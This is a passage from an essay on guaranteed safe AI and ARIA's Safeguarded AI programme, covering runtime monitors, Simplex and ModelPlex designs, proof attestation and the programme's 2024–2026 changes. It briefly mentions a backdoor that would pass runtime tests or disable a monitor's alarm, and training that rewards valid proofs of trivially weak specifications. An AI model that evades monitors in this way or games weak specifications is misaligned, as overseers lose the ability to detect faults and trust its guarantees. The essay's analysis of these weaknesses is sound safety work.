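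A search for counterexamples only recombines what the modellers have put in, so it can't find a factor they left out, such as the moon at Thule. An AI assistant that has read widely might do better by suggesting factors from outside the model, such as the effect of power cuts on traffic lights. Wrong suggestions would do little harm, because the auditors can judge each one on its merits. Researchers could measure how much such an assistant helps by deleting several factors known to matter from a well-tested grid model, then comparing how many of those factors engineers restore with and without the assistant.

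## Checking the model against a running system

An omission that every auditor misses may still be discovered once the controller is running, because the real system may do something the model rules out. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies, in its second technical reply, on a runtime monitor and a backup controller to deal with such errors in time.

### Monitor, backup and switch

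Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. They first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The monitor switches control between the main controller and the backup, and engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

In the transformer example, the proof assumes that each disturbance adds at most 1 degree. The monitor can calculate the disturbance from two temperature readings a minute apart by subtracting 0.9 times the old deviation from the new one. If the deviation goes from 10 degrees to 10.5, the disturbance was 10.5 − 9 = 1.5 degrees, so the proof's assumption is false.

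The transformer is still undamaged because the deviation, 10.5 degrees, is below the limit of 12. Suppose the backup cuts the load, which cools the transformer by an extra 2 degrees a minute. Even if another disturbance of 1.5 degrees arrives, the deviation falls to 0.9 × 10.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 8.95 degrees. Without the backup, a disturbance of that size every minute would take the deviation past 12 degrees in four minutes.

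The monitor doesn't need to identify the cause. It reacts the same way to a heatwave, a broken fan or a factor the modellers never thought of, as long as the cause affects the temperature. So people who can't write a correct model may still find out in time that theirs is wrong.

Engineers already use this method with learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports tests of a Simplex design in two kinds of simulation and then on a physical platform, where it supervised a controller trained by imitation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex to handle whatever design-time checks have missed. The aim is to let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold, without verifying the controller itself.

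### The black-box simplex design

In an ordinary Simplex system, someone has to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller turns it into a plan, which starts with that command and continues with others meant to bring the system to safety.
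3. A decision module uses the model to check that the plan keeps the system safe under every disturbance the model allows, even if the last command is repeated forever.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

If the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the system always has a safe plan to fall back on. Mehmood and colleagues use this argument to prove that the system stays safe in the model whatever the two controllers propose.

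Suppose the AI controller can raise the transformer's load, and the backup always cuts the load and keeps it cut. At a deviation of 9 degrees, the controller requests a load that adds 2 degrees in the next minute. The worst case is 0.9 × 9 + 2 + 1 = 11.1 degrees. If the backup then cuts the load, the deviation falls below 9 and stays there, so the module accepts the command. If the controller makes the same request at 11.1 degrees, the worst case is almost 13 degrees, so the module rejects the command and cuts the load. A controller that requested 2 extra degrees every minute would destroy the transformer if nothing stopped it, but the module can stop it by checking each command in turn.

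Ammann uses this design to answer Dickson's complaint that guarantees about the physical world would cover only short periods. On Ammann's account, the verifier has to look only about two steps ahead, to confirm that the backup could still recover. That is enough for checking the advanced controller's commands, but the backup plan that follows them must be safe permanently. This is easier to show if the system has a safe state in which it can remain, such as a car pulled over or a drone on the ground. The simulated aircraft in Mehmood and colleagues' work could not stop, so the initial backup plan was to fly in circles that never meet. An operator can leave one transformer at reduced load, but cutting power to a whole city is not a safe backup plan.

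The module's checks depend on how accurate its model is. Mehmood and colleagues assume the model is accurate, and point out that conventional control theory does too. In their simulation of three F-16s, which were required to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, an existing collision-avoidance system let two aircraft pass 175 feet apart, whereas black-box simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the existing system kept them 5,342 feet apart and black-box simplex only 1,600. With fifteen, the closest pair under black-box simplex were 1,500.5 feet apart.

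Those small margins are efficient but leave little room for error in the model. In the transformer example, the module accepts the request for 2 extra degrees when the deviation is 9. If the disturbance in that minute is 2 instead of 1, the deviation reaches 12.1 and the transformer is damaged before any monitor can react. The operators could restore the margin by having the module allow for larger disturbances. The calculation need not be slow, since Mehmood and colleagues' module took about 2 milliseconds to allow for disturbances to seven robots. But someone still has to decide how large the disturbances could be.

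### ModelPlex

A monitor also has to check the right things. An alarm that sounds when the transformer passes 12 degrees is useless for preventing damage, and on a more complicated system the right check may not be obvious. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the checks from the verified model. It starts from a logical formula stating that some run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. A theorem prover simplifies the formula in advance until only arithmetic remains. The monitor then checks the actual readings against the conditions that the prover could not prove for every run.

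Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres and the controller sets the flow at least once every 4 seconds. The verified rule allows an inflow of at most the remaining space divided by 4 seconds. With 98 litres in the tank, that is half a litre per second. ModelPlex provides three kinds of monitor:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. It would reject an inflow of 0.8 litres per second.
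- The model monitor compares successive readings. After 4 seconds at half a litre per second, the tank should hold 100 litres. If it holds 99, it may have a leak, and the model no longer describes it.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would be safe even if the tank departed from the model by a stated amount. If the real inflow could be 0.1 litres per second more than the controller asked for, this monitor would allow only 0.4.

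Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is safe at the latest reading if the model is safe, the system starts in a permitted state, and every pair of successive readings passes the model monitor. The prediction monitor extends this guarantee to the time before the next reading, but it requires limits on how far the real system can depart from the model and on the time between checks. Without such limits, the monitor can still trigger the backup, but Mitsch and Platzer promise only "best-effort mitigation". They write that no safety guarantee would be possible if the system could be arbitrarily far from the model.

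*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex goes beyond Simplex because its monitors are proved correct and check the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's decisions.

A monitor based on an exact model would switch to the backup constantly, because no sensor is exact. Modellers therefore have to build tolerances for sensor errors and ordinary disturbances into the model. Frequent alarms despite these tolerances suggest the model needs revising. An operator tired of alarms might widen the tolerances instead, which would make the monitor less likely to detect a real departure from the model.

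### Errors that a monitor misses or catches too late

A controller's bad command is easier to deal with than an error in the model's physics. The monitor can discard the command before it takes effect, but it can detect the physics error only from what has already happened, when "there is no way of reverting time" (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*).

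If the transformer's deviation is 10 degrees and a disturbance of 3.2 arrives, the deviation jumps to 12.2. The monitor correctly reports that the model is wrong, but too late to prevent the damage. The transformer can recover from 10 degrees only if no single disturbance exceeds 3. Using the monitor therefore replaces the assumption that disturbances never exceed 1 with the weaker assumption that they never exceed 3, which is easier to defend but still can't be established by the monitor.

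A faulty sensor can hide the problem. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 5 degrees. The monitor calculates a disturbance of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 every minute and finds nothing wrong, however hot the transformer gets. The same happens at any stuck reading up to 10. A second thermometer of the same make might fail in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to faults they share, and that different algorithms or types of sensor reduce this risk. The transformer's operators could add a current meter and estimate the heating from its readings.

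Measurement error causes difficulties even when the sensor works. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.2 degrees. When the monitor compares two readings, their combined error can make a disturbance of 1 look like 1.38, so the monitor has to accept anything up to 1.38. If every disturbance really is 1.38 and the readings are exact, each pair of readings passes while the deviation climbs towards 13.8 degrees.

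Mitsch and Platzer describe this weakness, using the example of an aircraft whose measured speed drifts a little at a time. They propose a monitor that carries forward what earlier readings have established. For the transformer, the monitor would take into account that the deviation never exceeds 10 in the model, so it would raise the alarm at the first reading above 10.2. Their proofs assume that sensors stay within their stated error, so this remedy doesn't help with the stuck thermometer.

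The monitor may also have no sensor for the quantity that matters. If the thermometer measures the transformer's oil, a blocked cooling duct could overheat part of the winding while the oil stays within its limits. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors can sometimes detect changes in an unmeasured quantity from its effects on measured ones, by checking whether any possible value would explain the readings. But a value that explains the readings may not be the actual value. In the ventilator example, the grid's sensors give no information about the patient's battery, so nobody may find out that it lasts only ninety minutes until the ventilator stops.

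The limited deployment periods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested can help with such hidden faults. The operators could require a technician to test the thermometer before each renewal of the certificate, since repeating the proof wouldn't reveal that the thermometer was stuck. With weekly renewals, a stuck thermometer would go unnoticed for at most a week. Ammann notes that a shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce the next one. The operators would also need a safe mode for the transformer, so that a late certificate doesn't cause a power cut.

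### What "guaranteed" can mean

Monitoring is still useful when a guarantee is conditional. For the transformer, the guarantee is that if no disturbance exceeds 1, the deviation never exceeds 10. Someone can be certain of that and still want to know whether any disturbance exceeds 1, which the monitor checks. Hatfield-Dodds objected under Ammann's reply that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee, but this doesn't hold for a conditional one.

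The monitor also makes possible a new guarantee about the whole arrangement. Suppose that no disturbance exceeds 2.5, the thermometer works, and the backup cuts the load as soon as the monitor detects a disturbance above 1. The first large disturbance can then take the deviation from 10 to at most 11.5, and the backup keeps it below 12 from then on. This guarantee holds in the hot year, when disturbances reach 1.5 and the original model is false. But the monitor can't confirm all the conditions the guarantee depends on.

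In the earlier calculation, the total risk was at most p + q, where p was the risk the certificate allowed and q was the chance that the model was wrong in a way that mattered. With a monitor, q has to cover only the errors that the monitor and the backup fail to handle. If they prevent harm in nine out of ten cases, a q of 1 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent. If p is one in ten thousand, the total then falls from 1.01 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Improving the proof alone could not achieve this reduction. Engineers can estimate how often the monitor and the backup prevent harm by creating faults on a test bench, but such tests cover only the faults the engineers think of.

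Hatfield-Dodds might reply that the monitor and the backup, which are ordinary engineering, then provide most of the safety. That is largely true for one transformer, since an experienced engineer could choose a sensible temperature for the alarm without proof. Proof adds more when the right moment to intervene is hard to judge, as with fifteen aircraft flying towards the same point.

The objection is a fair criticism of the name. "Guaranteed safe" states the conclusion but leaves out the conditions it depends on, and the remaining danger is that those conditions may not hold. Ammann denies that the approach promises "100% safety", but a reader could easily take the name that way. Thesis v2 is more careful and describes runtime monitoring as "defense-in-depth". For automated control, it proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, as in the second guarantee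 for the transformer.

### Whether the proof describes this machine

All of this assumes that the controller on site is the one in the proof, which Dickson thought would be hard to establish. Checking would mean taking the machine apart with access to its full design, and people who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine.

One way to apply the cryptographic methods Ammann proposed is to include in each certificate a fingerprint of the controller's code, a short string calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the code would change the fingerprint, so anyone with the file can check that the certificate belongs to it. To show that a distant machine is running that file, a secure chip in the machine can calculate the fingerprint of the loaded program and sign the result with a secret key. Ammann mentions flexHEG, a proposal to build such checks into the hardware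 that runs AI systems.

The fingerprint is a good way to identify which file the certificate covers. But the proof may be about a mathematical description of the controller, while the machine runs compiled code. Thesis v1 made it a stretch goal to compile neural networks into programs that reliably compute exactly the function that the verifier checked. For conventional controllers, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues had already built a chain of proofs from a verified model to an executable program in *VeriPhy* (2018), and tested the results on commercially available robots. Given their proofs, safety depends only on whether the model describes the physical environment faithfully, which verified monitors check while the robot runs.

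The signature is a weaker answer, because it requires people to trust the chip and its maker. Someone who extracts the secret key can sign a false statement about any program, though tamper-resistant hardware makes the key harder to extract.

Neither method checks what is connected to the computer. Suppose an electrician swaps the cables from the thermometers on two neighbouring transformers. The code, the fingerprint and the signature are all still correct, but the controller cuts the load on the cool transformer while the other overheats. The operators could find this mistake by raising the load on one transformer and watching which reading rises. A runtime monitor continuously tests the actual machine's behaviour in a similar way. It can catch many of the defects Dickson mentions, including a faulty part that sends wrong commands. But a backdoor that stays inactive until an attacker uses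 it would pass such tests, and one in the monitor itself could switch off the alarm.

In early 2025, Ammann presented guaranteed safe AI as a way to give parties assurances they could check without trusting one another. Thesis v2 treats much of this as unsolved, including how one organisation can rely on another's proof, for example when a regulator has to accept a manufacturer's safety case or one team builds on another's verified component. The recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question "and not some other system". Thesis v2 names zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and supply-chain security as relevant fields, but says that adapting them will take further work. This is a substantial concession to Dickson, but Thesis v2 does not concede that the problem can't be solved.

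A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A manufacturer could use one to convince a regulator that it has a valid certificate for the controller with a given fingerprint, while keeping the controller and the certificate secret. But the manufacturer couldn't also hide the world model and the specification, because the regulator has to read them to notice untested assumptions, such as a four-hour battery life.

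The recipient also has to check that the model's assumptions hold where the system will run. Suppose a manufacturer certifies the transformer controller for a mild climate, where disturbances stay below 1, and a company installs it where they reach 1.5. The fingerprint matches and the proof is valid, but the transformer can still overheat. The company needs local measurements of the disturbances, or at least a monitor and a backup that work under local conditions.

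## How the programme's plans changed between 2024 and 2026

Safeguarded AI was supposed to test these methods on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. Between 2024 and 2026, ARIA loosened a technical target, cancelled an area of research, changed the programme's director and made cybersecurity its first application. Some of these changes affect how well the programme can connect models to the world, although ARIA gave other reasons for them.

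### The revisions of 2024

Dalrymple revised thesis v1 in August 2024, the same month Dickson's essay appeared, so he was probably not responding to it. The revision let the machine-learning area use risk estimates that only approach the right answer as a computation runs longer. Dalrymple was unsure whether AI systems could find proofs of everything the programme wanted to certify, so a certificate could instead record a long random simulation. The checker would confirm that the simulation had followed the rules and taken its random numbers from a public source, so that no one could keep only the favourable runs.

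Suppose a model of a transformer has a heatwave one day in a thousand, and the transformer overheats on every such day. A simulation of 100 random days has a 90 per cent chance of containing no heatwave, in which case it would estimate the risk as zero. A simulation of 100,000 days would contain about 100 heatwaves and get the risk roughly right. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that such an estimate can miss an important possibility, although more computation makes it more trustworthy. Dalrymple therefore required the method to search actively for failures, which would find the heatwaves sooner.

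Running the simulation for longer can only bring its estimate closer to the risk in the model. If the model assumes that heatwaves come one day in a thousand, the simulation will settle on that figure even if they really come one day in a hundred. The revision allowed a new kind of error and did not directly address the critics' worry that the model may not match reality. It could help indirectly, because modellers can simulate a model that is too detailed for a proof, and the extra detail may bring it closer to reality.

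Dalrymple also decided to recruit application teams straight after the theorists instead of last, following feedback about whether the methods would work in practice. According to thesis v1, these teams would find out what customers needed, collect data, draft models and specifications by hand, and design tests of the models' predictions. These tests come closer to answering the critics than the rest of the revision does, because comparing a model with data can show that the model is wrong. Two to four full teams would follow, and Dalrymple wanted at least one organisation to use a safeguarded system in its real operations.

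### The end of the machine-learning area

ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for the machine-learning area, and one organisation was to receive £18 million. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple gave his reasons in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the area was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every proposal. When he mentioned this to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the CTO suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

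The cancelled area included much of the work on fitting models to data. Under thesis v1, its researchers would have trained AI systems to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, propose corrections to faulty data, and update a model using measurements from a running system. Given test records for old ventilator batteries, such an AI might have detected that few of them lasted four hours. ARIA is betting that general-purpose models will become able to do this work without special training.

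That may be right, but the strongest evidence is for other skills. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in a language for verifying Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. AI systems have become much better at proving since then. But each task supplied the specification, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an AI system can find out what is true of a grid or a battery.

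Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could also use the programme's open-source tools to train models, because a trusted proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. But this training would also reward valid proofs of weak specifications, such as a specification for an absolute-value program that can be satisfied by always returning 0.

Cancelling the area also removed one of the programme's planned demonstrations. The area was supposed to produce a learned controller for a complex system, at least in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better performance than uncertified controllers.

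### A new director and new priorities

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications. It had wanted a physical demonstration to show a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. This would have reduced the danger only if the riskiest models did not become openly available anyway. ARIA wrote that AI had advanced so quickly that this assumption was now false.

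Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director between 28 November 2025, when Dalrymple gave his interview as director, and May 2026, when thesis v2 named Ammann as director. In its announcement, ARIA said only that Dalrymple decided to become technical advisor after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations. It did not connect his decision with the criticism of the programme. Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him, and the tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

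Ammann gives two reasons for the new plan in thesis v2. The first is that AI progress had been faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tooling. This is more than the £14.2 million ARIA had offered software developers in early 2025 to build the programme's database and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The second is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful grid controller would help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Once ARIA stopped expecting such an agreement, a successful controller would achieve less.

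These reasons do not include the criticism that formal models may not match reality. Ammann had answered that criticism at length in early 2025. It may have influenced her choice of applications, but the published documents contain no evidence that it did.

### Ground truth and the trust base

The two plans differ on several points that matter to the dispute:

| | Thesis v1 (2024) | Thesis v2 (May 2026) |
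|---|---|---|
| What counts as ground truth | Mathematical models that people have audited, used as bounds on what might happen | Nothing has this name; assurance rests on specifications and the assumptions around them |
| Who audits | Teams of human experts, helped by AI systems of roughly human ability | A small human team overseeing many AI agents, with software that directs its attention |
| Which systems come first | Physical and operational systems, such as grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Software, then hardware and physical systems |
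| What is guaranteed | A limit on the probability that an AI system causes harm, or an estimate that converges on the right figure | That code, chips and controllers made by AI meet their specifications; for scientific models, perhaps only consistency |

Thesis v1 treated an audited model as a safe basis for other claims. In thesis v2, Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson would agree, since they complained that the hard part lies in those specs and assumptions. Ammann concludes that people need better tools for auditing. This puts the effort in the right place, but recognising that an assumption is important doesn't make it more likely to be true.

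The planned database's guarantees would still depend on its assumptions. It could refuse new entries that come without a proof, and any theorem stored in it would be "guaranteed true", according to thesis v2, provided the proof checker and the axioms are right. If a modeller entered a battery life of four hours as an axiom, the database would accept any conclusion proved from it, such as that a patient is safe during a two-hour power cut, whether or not the real battery lasts that long.

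Ammann also expects AI agents to be the database's main users, working on models and proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Thesis v1 expected AI systems with human or near-human ability to help draft models under expert supervision, and teams of people to audit the results. Thesis v2 doesn't specify how capable the agents must be, and it lists as an open question how much the programme's gains from AI will depend on the agents being aligned and reliable. The question matters most for agents that draft assumptions, because a proof checker can't catch a false assumption.

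### Consistent models that are false

Models of the climate, epidemics and the economy draw on many kinds of evidence, and scientists often disagree about what causes what. For such models, thesis v2 says that the programme may have to shift its target "from correctness to consistency". That shift would greatly change what a guarantee could mean.

A program can be correct because it has a specification to meet, but a model of an epidemic has no equivalent, since it ought to match the epidemic itself. A checker can still test whether the model's statements are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together in some possible world, even if some are false in the real one.

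Suppose the number of new infections doubles every five days. In one model, each infected person infects two others after five days, and in another, each infects four others after ten days. Both models fit the doubling exactly, because quadrupling in ten days is the same as doubling every five. Both also pass a consistency check, although at most one of them is true. Their predictions differ if the government prevents 60 per cent of infections. In the first model, each person then infects 0.8 others on average and the epidemic dies out, while in the second, each infects 1.6 others and it keeps growing.

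To choose between them, researchers would have to trace contacts and find out how long people usually take to infect others. A consistency check would prompt them to do this only if two teams had entered different figures, and it could not show which figure was wrong.

Thesis v2 says these fields may also need richer ways to represent uncertainty. Here the modellers could keep both models and accept only a policy that works in either. The government would then have to prevent more than 75 per cent of infections, to bring the second model's four new infections per case below one. This guarantee is sound if one of the two models is right. If people can also spread the disease in a way that neither model includes, the policy may fail even though the combined model contains no contradiction.

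Consistency is therefore a much weaker target than the one in thesis v1, where models had to bound what might actually happen, but it may well be the most a computer can check in these fields. Smith argued in 1985 that for software, too, a proof of correctness shows only that a program and its specification are consistent. But people can't choose how a disease spreads, as they can a program's specification, so they have to discover it.

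### Why software is easier to ground

In its call for proposals, ARIA justifies starting with cybersecurity by defining a field, "pure cyber", which covers attacks made by "sending bits through wires". The possible attacks are then bounded, and people can in principle describe them all. ARIA argues that if developers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no vulnerabilities left to find.

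One of ARIA's example targets is a verified server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. An attacker can send the server any bytes. A model that allows every sequence of bytes therefore includes whatever a real attacker sends, and nobody has to take measurements to justify it. The model is also useful, because a well-written server can reject any malformed message. The transformer's modellers, by contrast, needed evidence about weather and demand to set their limit on disturbances.

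ARIA makes pure cyber easier to model partly by defining it to exclude attacks that rely on tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers or taking physical measurements of a device. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA argues in its call that securing this part would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

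Models of software can also be wrong within these limits, as the attack on WPA2 showed. According to the call, the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically described only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities in these documents become apparent when two processors behave differently.

Another of ARIA's examples is a control program for private networks that use WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The program would decide which devices may reach which others, and a proof would show that only authorised devices can connect. The program would take the list of device identities as a trusted input, so someone would still have to check that each identity belongs to the right device. If an administrator registered an intruder's laptop under an employee's name, the program would let the intruder in and the proof would still hold.

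The call does address this kind of problem. It says that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and that trusted components may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned to spend £2 million to £3 million on an independent red team. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a system for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout. ARIA also wants operators of critical infrastructure to help get the specifications right, and requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

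The red-team attacks address the critics' concerns more directly than any other change since 2024. The red team attacks the running software, so it can expose a false assumption that the proof relies on. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) tells potential applicants that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". But one week of attacks can miss a flaw, and nobody could test a power grid this way, because a successful attack would cause a blackout.

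### A retreat or a change of order

One could read these changes as a retreat. ARIA cancelled the funding round for physical systems and replaced it with one for software, where the critics had always accepted that formal verification works. The new projects mostly need models of computers rather than the models of the physical world that Thesis v1 called for. On this reading, ARIA found that it could not ground the models it had promised, so it moved to software, where it could ground the models it needed.

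ARIA's documents describe a change in the order of work. Thesis v2 still names energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among its goals, and its list of possible applications includes medical devices, epidemics and robots that operate among people. It also keeps the idea of a specification that limits harm compared with doing nothing. Software comes first because AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent threat, and the programme plans to move on to hardware and physical systems as its tools mature. Dalrymple added in his interview with ARIA that information technology gives faster feedback, which matters more if AI will change society sooner.

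The theory teams' current work is good evidence for ARIA's account. They are still working on languages for continuous change, systems with infinitely many states, and uncertainty without probabilities. Much of this would be of little use in a programme aimed only at software. ARIA says the theory's ultimate goal is to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications, which is what Ammann had said the models must do.

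The timetable fits the first reading better. The programme finishes at the end of 2027, and the cybersecurity projects run until November of that year. Thesis v2 leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. Without one, the early projects will be the programme's main test on physical systems. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

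ARIA probably intends to postpone the physical projects rather than abandon them, since its stated reasons are plausible and it has kept paying for the more general mathematics. But if the programme ends before it returns to those projects, critics who doubted that anyone could ground a model of a hospital or a city will have little new evidence. A new call for physical projects in 2027 would make it much harder to argue that ARIA has retreated.

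### What the projects have delivered

According to the University of Oxford (2025), nine teams received early funding in April 2025 to work on applications, two of them led from Oxford. The call covered areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. When ARIA cancelled the second round, it let these projects run to their planned end and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

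One of the Oxford projects, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, set out to calculate guarantees for AI systems that manage business processes. The researchers planned to use probabilistic models and PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state, and to apply the method with companies. A business process is easier to observe than an epidemic because a company's computers may record each step, but the probabilities in the model still have to match what employees and customers do.

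ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS, a pharmaceutical supply chain project led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

These interviews are a sensible way to find out what a model should include, since someone who ships vaccines may mention customs delays that a mathematician would not think of. The interviews are weaker evidence that the model's numbers are right. If a model gives a range of two to six days for a refrigerated shipment, for example, the team could compare that range with a year of delivery records, looking especially at strikes and storms. ARIA's account of the project describes the models but reports no such comparison.

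In April 2026 two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, released a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which are formulas used to show that a system will settle into a stable state. For each part of a system, their method relies on assumptions about the other parts. A method like this could let a verifier check a large grid piece by piece, but people would still need evidence that each piece of the model is accurate.

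ARIA originally offered £20 million for the cybersecurity round and expected to fund three to six building teams and one red team. It reports that it is now backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in practical use. The projects' targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In early December 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals.

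The call set the start for 1 September 2026. A team that began then would have finished its first eight-week cycle in late October and be near the end of its second in early December. The first interim milestone comes after three cycles, so it is too early to judge the round by its results. The red team's reports should be especially useful, because they can show whether faults lie in the proofs, the specifications or the assumptions.

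### Hatfield-Dodds's demand and the bet on a lock

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but never deliver, and asked for a demonstration. Another participant in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought this unfair, because the position paper was less than a year old, ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests, and no researcher had promised a major result by then. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it is now weaker for physical systems because ARIA has cancelled the funding round that was to produce the full demonstrations.

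A verified SSH server that withstood the red team's attacks would be valuable and would show that AI can make strong proofs practical. It would not settle the argument with Hatfield-Dodds, who already accepted that the approach suits closed, well-understood fields. A better test would be a physical device whose proof depends on a model of how the device behaves.

Hatfield-Dodds has a bet on such a device. In 2024, under *Provably Safe AI*, a post that proposed a series of projects, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the position paper, accepted. Hatfield-Dodds stands to lose $10,000 and Goldhaber $1,000. They agreed on these terms:

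- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- If the lock passes that test, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
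- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, each gives half of their stake to charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance. A member of the team that runs the LessWrong forum agreed to settle disputes.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux", and it does involve most of the grounding problem on a small scale. The designers need a model of how its metal parts move, including the small differences between copies. They also need a definition of picking. One commenter asked whether using a specially built device that worked in a way no locksmith had thought of would count. Another replied that finding the right definition was a large part of the difficulty, and suggested letting the arbiter decide whether the designers had succeeded.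 The experts then test both the model and the definition by trying to open the lock.

Omohundro suggested a way to make the proof easier. In an ordinary lock, the parts that sense the shape of the key also check whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this by feeling how those parts respond. He would separate the two functions, so that nothing within the attacker's reach reveals anything about the right key. A proof could then cover many picking tools at once, including ones not yet invented, as long as the separation holds in the manufactured lock.

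Goldhaber later wrote under *Provably Safe AI* that he thought his chance of winning the bet had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and software work to start within the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. Ignoring a draw, he needs a chance of about 9 per cent to break even at these stakes, so he may no longer have thought the bet was a good one. The bet's first deadline is 31 December 2026.
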